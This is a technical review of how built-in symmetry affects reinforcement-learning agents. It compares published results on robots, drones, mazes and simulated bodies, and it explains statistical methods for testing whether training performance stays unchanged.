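The held-out task was reaching goals. The researchers froze the skills and trained a second policy to choose among them, so this test was not zero-shot either. With three or four runs per robot, the symmetric skills led to higher returns than skills learned with METRA, an existing method without built-in symmetry.

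The new task shared the assumed symmetry, partly because Chang and colleagues designed it that way. For the four-legged robot that received its state directly, goals appeared in a square around it, and a square looks the same after any quarter-turn. Another robot saw images of the floor. The colours of METRA's original floor showed the robot's position but lacked the assumed mirror symmetry, so Chang and colleagues used colours that vary with distance from the centre. Their results do not show how well the symmetric method would work on the original floor.

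In *Continual Vision-based Reinforcement Learning with Group Symmetries* (2023), Liu, Xu and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm on a sequence of tasks: sliding a plate, pressing a button, closing a drawer and reaching a point. Each task came in four arrangements that were rotated or mirrored versions of one another. The method kept one equivariant policy for each kind of task. To choose a policy, it compared invariant features of an episode's first four images with stored features, and started a new policy if no stored features were similar enough. Without invariant features, it could treat a mirrored drawer as a new kind of task.

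The method succeeded in 91% of attempts, compared with 60% when it used an ordinary network to process its inputs. The gain was largest for pressing the button (87% against 26%) and almost absent for reaching a point (98% against 97%). The symmetry linked different arrangements of one task, but a single equivariant policy for all four tasks succeeded in only 22% of attempts.

Liu and colleagues say that their method solves unseen tasks in a familiar group without further training, but the robot practised all four arrangements of each task, and they report no test on a held-out arrangement. They also transferred the policies to a real arm of a different make, which succeeded in 45% to 92% of attempts, depending on the task. They did not run an ordinary network on that arm, so it is unknown how much symmetry contributed there.

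### Four manoeuvres, one policy

Sharing a policy between tasks is harder if the tasks have different symmetries. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning of Drone Aerobatics by Exploiting Geometric Symmetries*, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained one policy to hover, flip, roll and orbit a target. A drone obeys the same physics whichever way it faces. Guo and colleagues argue that turning the scene about a vertical axis therefore does not matter for flips, rolls and orbits, but it does for hovering, where the drone must face a particular direction. They conclude that a strictly equivariant network can over-constrain a policy for all four tasks.

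They therefore made two additions. The first scales and shifts the network's inputs by amounts that depend on the commanded manoeuvre, so the network can break the symmetry. For example, adding (0, 1) to the vector (1, 0) and then turning the result a quarter-turn anticlockwise gives (−1, 1), whereas turning the vector first and then adding (0, 1) gives (0, 2). The second addition estimates the value of each manoeuvre separately during training. The table shows percentage success rates in simulation.

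| Network | Hover | Flip | Roll | Orbit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.3 | 58.1 | 1.4 | 98.1 |
| Equivariant | 81.1 | 71.5 | 22.7 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary, both additions | 98.6 | 89.3 | 84.4 | 99.9 |
| Equivariant, both additions | 99.9 | 95.8 | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| Equivariant, symmetric scaling and separate values | 94.9 | 99.2 | 87.7 | 100.0 |

Most of the equivariant network's failure seems to come from how it handled several tasks at once, rather than from strict symmetry. Its average of 44%, against 64% for the ordinary network, fits the argument about over-constraint, but its complete failure was in orbiting, which respects the symmetry by the researchers' own analysis. The network in the last row adjusts to the command in a way designed to preserve the symmetry and still averages 95.5%, which is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the argument. The version that can break the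 symmetry averages 98.9%, so strict symmetry may have lowered the average by about three points.

These tests did not use rotated copies. The drone's inputs describe its target relative to its own body, so they do not change when the whole scene turns. Even the ordinary network therefore behaves the same in every direction.

Guo and colleagues tested their drone on commands outside the training range. They trained it to orbit at up to 4 metres per second and tested it at up to 6, and they also asked for more rolls and for faster and slower flips than in training. A fast orbit is not a rotated copy of a slow one, so the symmetry does not cover these commands. They mixed familiar and unseen commands in the tests and did not report separate scores. The full equivariant version completed every orbit, so it must have completed those at unseen speeds, but the ordinary network with the same additions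 completed 99.9% of all orbits. The flip results are weaker evidence about unseen speeds, because a flip counted as a success once the drone had turned through half a circle, however fast it was rotating.

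## Does performance on the training task really stay unchanged?

With larger *StarCraft II* teams, the equivariant network seemed to win more battles mainly because it had learned the five-unit game better, rather than because it transferred better. By contrast, the claim for the Symmetry-Invariant Transformer is that symmetry helps on unseen tasks while performance on the training task stays comparable. Whether training performance stays similar depends on what researchers compare.

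### Three meanings of "unchanged"

A *learning curve* plots an agent's return against the amount of training. The curves below are invented. S marks a symmetric agent, O an ordinary one, and * a point where their returns are equal. The numbers along the bottom are millions of training steps.

```
return
  90 |               S   S   S   *   *   *   *
  80 |           S           O
  70 |                   O
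  60 |       S       O
  50 |
  40 |           O
  30 |   S
  20 |       O
  10 |   O
     +----------------------------------------
         1   2   3   4   5   6   7   8   9  10
```

The symmetric agent reaches a return of 80 after 3 million steps and the ordinary agent after 6 million, so symmetry doubles the *learning speed*. Both agents end at 90, so the *final return* is unchanged. The difference in *return at a fixed budget* depends on the budget. After 3 million steps, the symmetric agent's return is 80 and the ordinary agent's is 40, but after 8 million steps they are equal. Researchers could therefore correctly report either that symmetry doubles the return or that it has no effect, depending on the budget they chose.

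The "final" return is often simply the return when training stopped. If these runs had ended at 5 million steps, the final returns would have been 90 and 70. The Atari results that Weissenbacher and colleagues call comparable mostly come from short runs of 100,000 actions. Learning curves can also cross, so the faster learner can finish with the lower return.

Counting steps also doesn't measure how much computation each step takes. An agent that needs half as many steps saves no time if its network takes twice as long to run. This matters less on a real robot, where collecting experience is usually the slow part.

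### When symmetry should save only time

Building in the symmetry does not change the best possible return in a group-invariant environment. Such an environment always has an equivariant optimal policy, and a large enough ordinary network can represent that policy too.

Suppose each training episode uses the small maze or one of its three rotated copies, chosen at random, and an agent needs 1,000 episodes in a maze to master it. A symmetric agent can apply what it learns in each episode to all four mazes, so it needs about 1,000 episodes in total. An ordinary agent that shares nothing between the mazes needs about 4,000, but after that it also solves all four. Real networks usually apply some of what they learn from one image to similar ones, so the saving should be smaller.

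If the agent trains only on the original maze, even this advantage disappears. Both agents have to learn the right move in the same six cells, and neither sees a turned copy. The symmetric network might still learn faster by recognising a corner in any orientation, but the orbits of whole states don't imply that it will. Learning should speed up most when training includes many equivalent states. Even a single task can include them. In CartPole, for example, the pole falls both left and right.

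These arguments assume that the networks can represent and find the best policy. Cioba and colleagues prove that a standard procedure reaches an optimal equivariant policy if it starts from symmetric value estimates and makes no approximation errors, but they add that such guarantees do not apply in practice. A symmetric design can lack an operation that the task needs, which is partly why Hongbo Wang's equivariant model had no advantage at familiar orientations. Wang and colleagues point out that an ordinary network trained on transformed data has to learn the symmetry as well as the task, so it often needs more training and more capacity. A small ordinary network could therefore finish with a lower return even if its training covers every orientation.

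### When the return should improve too

If training stops before the ordinary agent has caught up, the symmetric agent has the higher return. The difference can be very large when rewards are hard to find.

Suppose an agent that has not yet found the goal has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching it by luck in each episode, and one success is enough to learn the route. Training lasts 2,000 episodes, 500 in each of four orientations. A symmetric agent needs one lucky episode in any orientation to learn the route in all four, and its chance of getting one is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. An ordinary agent that shares nothing between orientations needs one lucky episode in each, and its chance is (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰)⁴, or about 2%.

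The ordinary agent would find all four routes if it kept exploring and had unlimited training. But many agents explore less as training goes on, or settle into a mediocre routine that already earns some reward, so the difference can be permanent.

The Rubik's cube experiments of Mazouz and colleagues fit this pattern. On three-by-three cubes, the ordinary agent solved 98.7% of scrambles, and the two symmetric agents solved 99.3% and 99.0%. On four-by-four cubes, the ordinary agent solved 61.7%, and the symmetric agents solved 97.0% and 95.0%. The ordinary agent used the same network and training settings as the canonicalising agent, which was the better of the two symmetric ones. Each run had a fixed length, so the experiment does not show how well the ordinary agent would have done with longer training.

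### CartPole, a grid world and Pong

Van der Pol and colleagues made one of the most careful comparisons of learning on the training task. Their agents played CartPole, Pong and a chase on a seven-by-seven grid whose edges wrap around. In the chase, the agent earns 1 for catching its prey and loses 0.1 on each step without a catch. The prey starts in a random place and usually stands still, so the agent sees it in every direction during training.

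They tried several learning rates for each network and reported the best curve. (The learning rate sets how much the weights change at each update.)

| Environment | Runs per setting | Learning rates tried | Best for symmetric network | Best for ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 25 | 7 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Grid world | 20 | 6 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Pong | 15 | 3 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |

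With the learning rate tuned separately for each network, the symmetric network learned faster in all three environments. Its best learning rate was ten times the ordinary network's in CartPole but a third of it in the grid world, so a single shared rate could have favoured either one.

The paper reports learning curves rather than final returns, and it has no test on unseen tasks. The Pong runs were also short, at 15 million frames when 50 to 200 million is typical. The results are therefore strong evidence about learning speed but weak evidence about final return.

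The researchers also tested whether the gain came from symmetry or from their unusual layers, which are adjustable combinations of fixed matrices. They built similar networks from random matrices and from deliberately non-symmetric ones. The symmetric version learned fastest. However, in CartPole and Pong the non-symmetric matrices did better than the random ones, so the choice of matrices can affect learning speed for reasons other than symmetry. The researchers call this result curious and say it needs more investigation.

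The networks had similar numbers of trainable weights but needed different amounts of computation. In the grid world, one layer of the ordinary network connects 16 maps to 32, which takes 16 × 32 = 512 filters. The symmetric network has half as many channels, but each channel has four orientations, so the same layer connects 32 maps to 64 and takes 2,048 filters. Only 512 of these are independent, since the rest are rotated copies, but the computer has to apply them all. The layer therefore needs about four times as much computation for the same number of trainable weights.

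In Pong, only the agent's image-processing layers were symmetric. The same design gave a much smaller improvement in the Atari game Breakout. The researchers suggest that the final layers, which were not symmetric, may have cancelled some of the benefit, and that this may matter more in Breakout because it is more complex.

### Reflex: mirror symmetry in simulated bodies

Zhen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do report final returns in *Reflex*. Their method encourages mirror symmetry during training rather than building it into the network, so it is not strictly a symmetry prior. It still shows how knowledge of a symmetry can affect an agent's performance on its training task.

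For agents that learn with PPO, the method adds two penalties to the training objective:

w [ ‖π(gs) − gπ(s)‖² + (V(gs) − V(s))² ].

Here g is the mirror image, π(s) is the policy's preferred action and V(s) is the agent's estimate of the state's value. Suppose the agent pushes a cart to the right with force 0.6, but in the mirrored state pushes it to the left with force 0.4. The second action should be −0.6 but is −0.4, so the first penalty is 0.2² = 0.04 before weighting. The weight w starts at 0.1 and falls steadily to zero, so by the end the agent is no longer penalised for asymmetry.

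The researchers also adapted soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that stores its experience and learns from it repeatedly. The agent estimates an action's value from both the original and mirrored outcomes, then trains both versions towards the average of the two estimates. If the estimates are 10 and 14, the target for both is 12.

The table shows final returns averaged over five runs. The first three tasks involve balancing poles on a cart. In the others, a two-legged or four-legged body learns to move forwards, and the mirror image swaps its left and right limbs.

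| Task | PPO | PPO with *Reflex* | SAC | SAC with *Reflex* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pole | 796 ± 153 | 893 ± 6 | 995.6 | 996.7 |
| Three poles | 144 ± 1 | 155 ± 7 | 174.8 | 190.2 |
| Double pendulum | 5,894 ± 259 | 6,175 ± 771 | 9,343 | 9,347 |
| WalkerRun | 148 ± 57 | 183 ± 57 | 754 | 810 |
| Walker2d | 2,724 ± 890 | 3,673 ± 339 | 4,488 | 5,043 |
| Ant | 2,809 ± 1,017 | 3,729 ± 666 | 4,756 | 5,375 |

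With SAC, the returns for one pole and the double pendulum barely changed, because both agents were already close to the maximum. However, *Reflex* reached the ordinary agent's final return sooner in these tasks. With PPO, it reached that level after 40% to 63% of the training run, depending on the task.

Ordinary PPO had probably not finished learning in the three walking tasks. In WalkerRun, it scored 148, while ordinary SAC scored 754. The PPO gains of 24% to 35% in these tasks are therefore better described as gains at a fixed training budget than as improvements in final return. Early pressure towards symmetry may also have helped some agents avoid a poor, lopsided way of walking. Longer runs would help separate the two explanations.

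Five runs leave a lot of uncertainty. If the spreads in the table are standard deviations, as in the paper's plots, the 95% confidence interval for the PPO gain in Walker2d runs from about −140 to 2,030. Of the six PPO gains, only the one for three poles has an interval that excludes zero. The six are more convincing together because they all go in the same direction, which would happen by chance about one time in 32 if symmetry made no difference.

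Tuning may explain part of the advantage. Zhen and colleagues tried four values of w and found that 0.1 worked best, while 0.25 and 0.5 made learning unstable. Their symmetric SAC agent also had a higher learning rate and larger batches than the ordinary agent in the table. An ordinary agent with those settings was unstable, so the settings alone did not produce the gain. But the ordinary agent might also have improved with equally thorough tuning.

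Other training-task results vary more, and performance does not always stay the same when symmetry is built in. Symmetry made little difference to the robots that trained on both kinds of door, helped the large robot-control model in its usual orientation, and came with a lower score for Tang and Ha's pole-balancing agent.

### Comparing the two gains

To test the claim for a particular design, we need four average returns: each agent's return on the training tasks and on the unseen ones. Let

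- T = symmetric agent's training return − ordinary agent's training return
- U = symmetric agent's unseen return − ordinary agent's unseen return
- D = U − T.

D is the gain on unseen tasks minus the gain in training. Rearranging the terms shows that it also equals the ordinary agent's generalisation gap minus the symmetric agent's.

The three experiments in this table are invented. Scores run from 0 (random play) to 100 (the best possible return) and are scaled separately for training and unseen tasks.

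| Experiment | Ordinary (training / unseen) | Symmetric (training / unseen) | T | U | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 / 50 | 81 / 62 | 1 | 12 | 11 |
| B | 70 / 50 | 82 / 63 | 12 | 13 | 1 |
| C | 80 / 50 | 68 / 50 | −12 | 0 | 12 |

Only A fits the claim. In B, the symmetric agent is better at both the training and unseen tasks, and its gain on unseen tasks is about what we would expect from its better training score. D is large in C only because the symmetric agent got worse at the training tasks. The claim therefore requires both a positive D and a T close to zero.

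If the unseen tasks are exact rotated copies of the training tasks, an equivariant agent has no generalisation gap, so D equals the ordinary agent's gap. New levels would be a more informative test, because symmetry doesn't guarantee that the equivariant agent will perform as well on them as on the training tasks.

"Close to zero" needs a definition. In an *equivalence test*, researchers choose a margin before the experiment and then try to rule out any difference larger than that. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends basing the margin on the smallest effect that would be of interest. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, apply the method to training runs. The two agents pass at the usual 5% error level if the 90% confidence interval for T lies entirely inside the margin. With n runs of each agent and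 standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the interval is

T ± t √(s₁²/n + s₂²/n),

where t is a constant from a standard statistical table.

Suppose experiment A has 12 runs of each agent, a margin of 3 points, and a standard deviation of 2.5 in both sets of training scores. The standard error of T is 1.02 and t is 1.72, so the interval for T is 1 ± 1.75, or −0.8 to 2.8. This interval lies inside the margin, so the training scores count as equivalent.

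Each run's training and unseen scores come from the same trained network, so they are not independent. We therefore calculate the interval for D from the gap between the two scores in each run. If these gaps have a standard deviation of 6 for both agents, the 95% interval for D is 11 ± 5.1, or 5.9 to 16.1. The whole interval is above zero, so experiment A supports both halves of the claim.

The comparison also has to be fair:

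- **Training budget.** Researchers should fix it in advance, along with the meaning of "unchanged" that they intend to test.
- **Tuning.** Each agent should get the same number of trial settings, with fresh runs for the final comparison.
- **Size and computing cost.** Matching the number of weights can leave the symmetric network doing several times the work, as in the grid world. One solution is to compare it with two ordinary networks, one with the same number of weights and one that needs the same amount of computation.

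The test can also fail when both agents solve every training level, because T is then zero however much their abilities differ. The training tasks therefore have to be hard enough to separate good agents from very good ones.

### Why finding no difference does not show equality

Suppose experiment A had only three runs of each agent, with the same averages and standard deviations. The 90% interval for T would be 1 ± 4.4, or −3.4 to 5.4. It contains zero, so an ordinary significance test would find no significant difference. But it also contains a loss of 3 points and a gain of 5, so the experiment would be too small to show that the agents are equal.

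A statistical test can miss a real difference, especially when there are few runs or the effect is small. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019) examines how both factors affect the usual tests. Finding no significant difference, particularly over few runs, therefore does not show that symmetry leaves training performance unchanged.

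The opposite mistake is to treat every statistically significant difference as important. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning (2023)* warns that with enough runs, even a negligible difference becomes significant. It recommends plotting the difference between two learning curves with its confidence interval, which shows how large the difference is at each stage of training. In its example, two agents' curves look almost the same early in training, and plotting their difference makes the comparison clearer.

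Showing equivalence can take many more runs than researchers usually do. Knopov and Shvai re-examined a comparison of two image classifiers that used two runs of each. The classifiers' scores differed by less than 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, within the 0.01 margin for equivalence, but the comparison had only about a 3% chance of establishing equivalence. It would have needed 12 runs of each for an 80% chance, even if the two methods were exactly equal.

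The number depends on how much the runs vary. If two agents are truly equal, a standard approximation for an 80% chance of passing is

n ≈ 17 (s / margin)²,

where n is the number of runs per agent. For experiment A this gives about 12. For the PPO agents in Ant, whose scores varied much more, a margin of 10% of the ordinary agent's return would require about 160 runs of each. The Atari comparison behind the word "comparable" had three.

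## What happens when the assumed symmetry is only partly true?

If an environment obeys a symmetry exactly, building that symmetry into an agent does not lower the best return it can reach. Few real environments obey one exactly. A robot arm has a fixed base, a tilted camera's image does not simply rotate when the scene does, and the walls of a room stay put when the agent and its goal move. In such environments, the effect of building in a symmetry depends on where the symmetry fails and whether the agent acts there.

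### One maze, three cases

Suppose the walls of the small maze are fixed, and the agent observes only its own position and the goal's. Rotating this observation moves the agent and the goal but not the walls. The agent trains in all four arrangements, and an equivariant network has to rotate its first move to match each one.

| Clockwise turn | Agent starts | Goal | Turned first move | Best first move |
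|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | bottom left | top right | up | up |
| 90° | top left | bottom right | right | right |
| 180° | top right | bottom left | down | left |
| 270° | bottom right | top left | left | up |

When the arrangement is rotated by 90°, rotating the best move by the same angle still gives the best move. At 180° the rotated move leads into a dead end, and at 270° it leads into a wall. A deterministic equivariant policy must rotate its move by the same angle as the arrangement, so it can solve at most two of the four arrangements, while an ordinary network could learn all four.

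Wang, Park and colleagues (2022) distinguish three cases in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry*. Let f(x) be the right answer, here the best move, for input x.

- *Correct equivariance*: the transformed input gx occurs in the data, and f(gx) = g f(x).
- *Incorrect equivariance*: gx occurs in the data, but f(gx) ≠ g f(x).
- *Extrinsic equivariance*: gx never occurs in the data.

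The same network can have correct, incorrect and extrinsic equivariance in different parts of its input space. *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (2023) therefore classifies each pair of an input and a transformation separately, and *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (2025) does the same. Starting from the original arrangement, the 90° turn is correct and the other two are incorrect. If the agent could see the whole map, all three turns would be extrinsic, because they would also turn the walls, and this environment never produces maps with turned walls.

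### When the right answer contradicts the symmetry

Incorrect equivariance puts a ceiling on performance. An invariant classifier has to give the same answer to every member of an orbit, so it does best by choosing the commonest right answer. Let c_p be the fraction of inputs in orbits where that answer is right for a share p of the members. Wang and colleagues prove that

accuracy ≤ Σ c_p p.

The maze limits an equivariant policy in a similar way. When the four best first moves are turned back to the original orientation, they are up, up, right and right, so the policy can get at most half of them correct.

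The researchers tested the bound with pairs of pictures of three toy ducks. The second picture showed the ducks rotated by a multiple of 45°, and the network had to identify the rotation. To break the symmetry, the researchers reversed the direction of rotation in the label whenever the yellow duck was to the left of the orange one. This did not affect the quarter of examples with rotations of 0° or 180°, which are the same in both directions. In the other three quarters, half of each orbit now had the opposite label, so an equivariant network could get at most half of these examples right. The bound is therefore 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 62.5%. The equivariant network's accuracy matched it, and an ordinary network did better.

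Another experiment mirrored a robot's camera image at random on every step, without changing what the robot should do. The equivariant agent had to mirror its command whenever the image was mirrored, and it barely learned, while an ordinary agent still learned a useful policy.

A symmetry can also hold approximately. In the game CarFlag, from *Equivariant Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, a car must reach a goal whose location it can learn only by visiting an information region. The game is symmetric when this region is at the centre of the world. The researchers moved the region off centre, then trained and tested each agent on the same version of the game. The table shows success rates in per cent, with the standard deviation.

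| Version | Offset | Equivariant | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a line | −5 | 95 ± 3 | 72 ± 33 |
| On a line | 5 | 99 ± 3 | 76 ± 24 |
| On a line | −10 | 51 ± 6 | 78 ± 8 |
| On a line | 10 | 44 ± 7 | 70 ± 22 |
| On a grid | −1 | 58 ± 24 | 38 ± 13 |
| On a grid | 1 | 71 ± 14 | 30 ± 3 |
| On a grid | −2 | 38 ± 11 | 31 ± 4 |
| On a grid | 2 | 41 ± 12 | 28 ± 2 |

On the line, the equivariant agent did well at an offset of 5 but failed about half the time at an offset of 10, where the ordinary agent did better. A mirror-symmetric agent cannot learn to head right from every position, even if the region is always on the right. It can still sweep across the middle, which may be why a small offset did little harm. On the grid, the equivariant agent outperformed the ordinary agent at every offset tested, though only slightly at an offset of 2.

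### Tilted cameras

When a camera looks straight down at a table, turning the objects rotates the picture. When the camera is tilted, turning the objects also changes their apparent shape and size, so a network that is equivariant to picture rotations has the wrong symmetry. Rotating one of the tilted camera's pictures gives a view of a table standing on its side. Because the camera never sees such a view, the symmetry is extrinsic, and the network's outputs for the rotated pictures cannot count as mistakes.

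Assuming a symmetry that is only partly true can even help. Wang and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm on five tasks, including picking up a block and opening a drawer, with a fixed camera that viewed the scene at an angle. Over four runs, the equivariant agent outperformed all the comparison agents, which had similar numbers of weights.

The researchers then removed the floor pattern and most of the arm from view and lowered the camera step by step. The equivariant agent performed worse as the picture's symmetry moved further from the scene's, with most of the drop coming between 30° and 15° above the horizontal. The ordinary agent performed about the same throughout, except that it got better at pulling and pushing blocks, perhaps because a low camera shows the gripper's height more clearly.

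The researchers explain the benefit with the example of a network that must label points on a ring, blue on the left and orange on the right. All the points are at about the same distance from the centre, so a rule that ignores distance is extrinsic. The rule still makes the boundary between the colours easier to learn, because the network has fewer boundaries to choose from. The example offers an intuition but doesn't prove that extrinsic symmetry helps in general. In seven other control tasks, equivariant agents learned faster even though a chequered floor and a starry background broke the symmetry. When the researchers tilted or rolled the camera in some of these tasks, equivariant and non-equivariant agents ended with similar returns.

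These experiments all tested the agents on their training task, where the rotated pictures never appear. Zero-shot transfer can require an agent to act on inputs that were extrinsic during training. For example, if every drawer in training faces the same way, a turned drawer is extrinsic until the test. It then matters a great deal whether the symmetry holds for those inputs, and the training score does not measure this.

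### A move missing from training

In *Learning Symmetric Embeddings for Equivariant World Models*, Park, Biza and colleagues (2022) tested three world models outside their training data. The models predicted how five blocks would move on a grid seen from an angle. The first was an ordinary model, and the second was equivariant to rotations of the picture, which is the wrong symmetry for this view. In the third, an ordinary network processed the picture and passed its output to an equivariant predictor, so the model could learn how the picture changes when the scene turns.

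When the training data included all four moves, the model with the wrong symmetry predicted very well. The researchers then removed every "left" move from training and tested on all four. The table shows how often the model's prediction for ten steps ahead was closer to the true outcome than to any other state in the test set.

| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.3% ± 14 |
| Equivariant to picture rotations | 83.7% ± 36 |
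| Learned link to an equivariant predictor | 99.9% ± 0.0 |

The third model succeeded because the command goes straight to the predictor, where the symmetry is exact. Once the predictor has learned "up", it can handle "left" as the same move turned by 90°. Park and colleagues prove that if every command is a transformed version of a training command, the error on all of them is at most the error on the training commands plus two terms that measure how far the model departs from the true symmetry.

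The researchers conclude that building in the wrong picture symmetry limits extrapolation. On average, it still did better than no symmetry, and the spread of 36 points suggests that it worked in most runs and failed badly in at least one. When the view was flat and the picture symmetry exact, the network with built-in symmetry predicted 100% correctly after training only on "up", compared with 2.8% for an ordinary network. On a two-jointed arm, with the second joint pushed in only one direction during training, the three models' results were too close and too variable to tell apart.

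This test measures prediction on unseen commands, so it does not show how much reward an agent would lose. Models with the imperfect symmetry also predicted better than models with none in most of Hongbo Wang's tests in a distorted simulated world.

### How a small mismatch grows

A symmetry that fails in one place can distort an agent's value estimates elsewhere. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments*, calculate how large this distortion can get. From the true environment N they construct a symmetric one, E, by averaging over the group:

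R_E(s, a) = average of R_N(gs, ga)

T_E(s, a, s′) = average of T_N(gs, ga, gs′).

The mismatch in rewards is ε_R(s, a) = |R_N(s, a) − R_E(s, a)|. The mismatch in transitions, ε_T(s, a), is half the sum over s′ of |T_N(s, a, s′) − T_E(s, a, s′)|. It ranges from 0, when both environments give the same probabilities, to 1, when they have no outcome in common. One round of value iteration in E instead of N then introduces an error of at most

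δ(s, a) = ε_R(s, a) + 2γ V_max ε_T(s, a),

where V_max is the largest possible reward divided by 1 − γ.

These errors accumulate. Let Δ be the largest difference between the optimal values in the two environments, and δ the largest one-step error. Each value consists of an immediate reward and γ times the value of what follows. The two environments can therefore differ by at most δ in the current step and γΔ in everything after it, which gives

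Δ ≤ δ + γΔ, and so Δ ≤ δ / (1 − γ).

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the value error can be 100 times the one-step error, so a reward mismatch of 0.01 can produce a value error of 1.

A simple case reaches this limit. An agent repeatedly chooses between stepping left and stepping right in a situation that is its own mirror image. Each step right earns a reward of 0.02 and each step left earns nothing. In the averaged environment, both steps earn 0.01, so the mismatch is 0.01. Always stepping right has a true value of 0.02 / 0.01 = 2, but its value in the averaged environment is 0.01 / 0.01 = 1. The error also reduces the agent's return, because a mirror-symmetric policy has to step left and right equally often and so earns 1 instead of 2.

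Value errors do not always matter this much, because an agent still acts correctly if its estimates rank the actions in the right order. The bound is also very loose when transitions differ. Suppose a wall blocks a move in one orientation but not the other three. The averaged environment lets the move succeed three times in four, so ε_T is 0.75 at the wall. If the largest reward is 1, then V_max is 100 and δ is 2 × 0.99 × 100 × 0.75 = 148.5. The bound on the value error is 14,850, although no value in the environment can exceed 100. The theory is therefore more useful for explaining how errors spread than for predicting their size.

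Chang and colleagues show how errors spread in a grid world with fixed obstacles. They rotated the goal by 90° and compared the optimal values before and after. The errors were large around the obstacles and extended into the open cells beyond.

### Switching the symmetry off where it fails

The researchers' solution is an agent with two value networks, one equivariant (Q_E) and one unconstrained (Q_N), and a *gate* λ that chooses between them:

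Q(s, a) = (1 − λ(s, a)) Q_E(s, a) + λ(s, a) Q_N(s, a).

The gate λ(s, a) should be 1 where the symmetry fails and 0 elsewhere. In the theory, the gate multiplies the one-step error by 1 − λ(s, a), so a perfect gate removes the error.

The agent has to learn where the symmetry fails. It trains two more networks to predict the next state, one equivariant and one unconstrained. With the wall that blocks one move in four, the equivariant predictor can at best give the move a 75% chance of success in every orientation. The unconstrained predictor can learn that the move always fails in one orientation and always succeeds in the others. Their predictions therefore differ by 0.75 in the blocked orientation, by 0.25 in the other three, and hardly at all where the symmetry holds. The agent labels unusually large differences as symmetry breaking and trains the gate on those labels. When the agent chooses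 actions, a second gate takes only the state as input and switches to the unconstrained policy if any action in that state appears to break the symmetry.

The researchers had to set a threshold for "unusually large", and they used different values for grids with few obstacles and grids with many. They found that a rough estimate of how often the symmetry fails was enough to choose the threshold.

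Their grid world is a larger version of the maze with fixed walls. It has 15 by 15 cells, and the agent observes only its own position and the goal's. Over five runs of 100,000 steps, the results were as follows:

- With no obstacles, the gated agent left the symmetry on almost everywhere and matched the strictly equivariant agent.
- As the number of obstacles rose to 40, the strict agent's return fell fastest, while the gated agent stayed ahead of all the others.
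- When half the obstacles became passable but cost the agent 0.5, so that some of the mismatch was in the rewards, the gated agent again did best.
- When moves went astray 35% of the time, the strict agent recovered to a reasonable level, even with 40 obstacles. An agent that keeps walking into a wall can then slip past it by chance.

The researchers also trained simulated bodies to move and robot arms to reach a target, with eight runs per body and five per arm.

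| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Swimmer | Strict symmetry had one of the highest final returns; the gated agent ended slightly lower |
| Hopper (one leg) | The gated agent learned fastest; the ordinary agent ended slightly higher |
| Ant (four legs) | The gated agent learned fastest and ended highest |
| Fetch Reach (position only) | The gated and strict agents did about equally well |
| UR5e Reach (position and orientation) | The strict agent became unstable or collapsed; the gated agent did best |

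The symmetry is nearly exact in Swimmer, so a gate has little to correct there. The symmetry is less exact in UR5e Reach, where the arm can collide with things, touch the floor and get into positions in which its joints limit its movement. The gated agent handled these cases by relying more on its unconstrained network.

Chang and colleagues say the method's main limitations are that the extra predictors and gates slow training, and that it gains little over an ordinary agent when the symmetry fails nearly everywhere. Gravity breaks the symmetry this widely for a body that can tip over, because a symmetry under all rotations would treat "down" like any other direction. They also tested each agent only in the environment where it was trained. The gate is trained on transitions the agent has experienced, so its training data contain no direct evidence about a wall that first appears in a new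 task.

### Softer constraints

*Approximate equivariance* relaxes the constraint throughout the network instead of switching it off in places. Finzi, Benton and Wilson (2021), in *Residual Pathway Priors for Soft Equivariance Constraints*, give each layer two weight matrices,

W = A + B,

where A is equivariant and B is free. Training adds a penalty proportional to ‖A‖² / σ_A² + ‖B‖² / σ_B². In their physics experiments, σ_A² was 100,000 and σ_B² was 1, so weights of a given size cost 100,000 times as much in B as in A. The network therefore uses B only for what A cannot represent.

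In the CartPole example, a symmetric layer had the weights (1, −3, 1, −1) for pushing left and (−1, 3, −1, 1) for pushing right. Suppose a steady wind makes 3.2 a better weight than 3 in the second row. The closest symmetric matrix has −3.1 and 3.1 in place of −3 and 3.2, and B adds 0.1 to each. The high penalty applies only to this correction.

Finzi and colleagues first used such networks to predict the motion of physical systems. The soft network matched a strict one when the symmetry was exact and an ordinary one when the symmetry was wrong. When the symmetry was only approximate, as with a pendulum in wind, the soft network did better than both.

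The results in reinforcement learning were less consistent. Soft symmetry made agents learn faster in five of six simulated bodies, but made training unstable in the sixth, a humanoid. The researchers plotted the best average return reached so far at each point, which hides any later decline. In a separate test of world models, soft symmetry reduced the prediction error over 100 steps from 3.9% to 2.75% for Swimmer and from 9.8% to 7.0% for Hopper, but increased it from 16.0% to 20.0% for Ant. None of these tests involved unseen tasks.

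In Chang and colleagues' grid world with impassable obstacles, soft symmetry brought only small gains over an ordinary agent. A single penalty for the whole network is a poor fit for an environment that is symmetric in most places and very asymmetric in a few, and suits a mild, steady effect such as wind better. Guo and colleagues' drone, whose network could break its symmetry according to the commanded manoeuvre, falls between these two cases.

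Other methods learn the symmetries, so the designer does not have to specify a rotation or reflection in advance. *Structuring Value Representations via Geometric Coherence in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes a method that learns pairs of transformations, one that alters the agent's internal description of a state and one that relabels its actions. A penalty encourages the action values to stay the same when both are applied.

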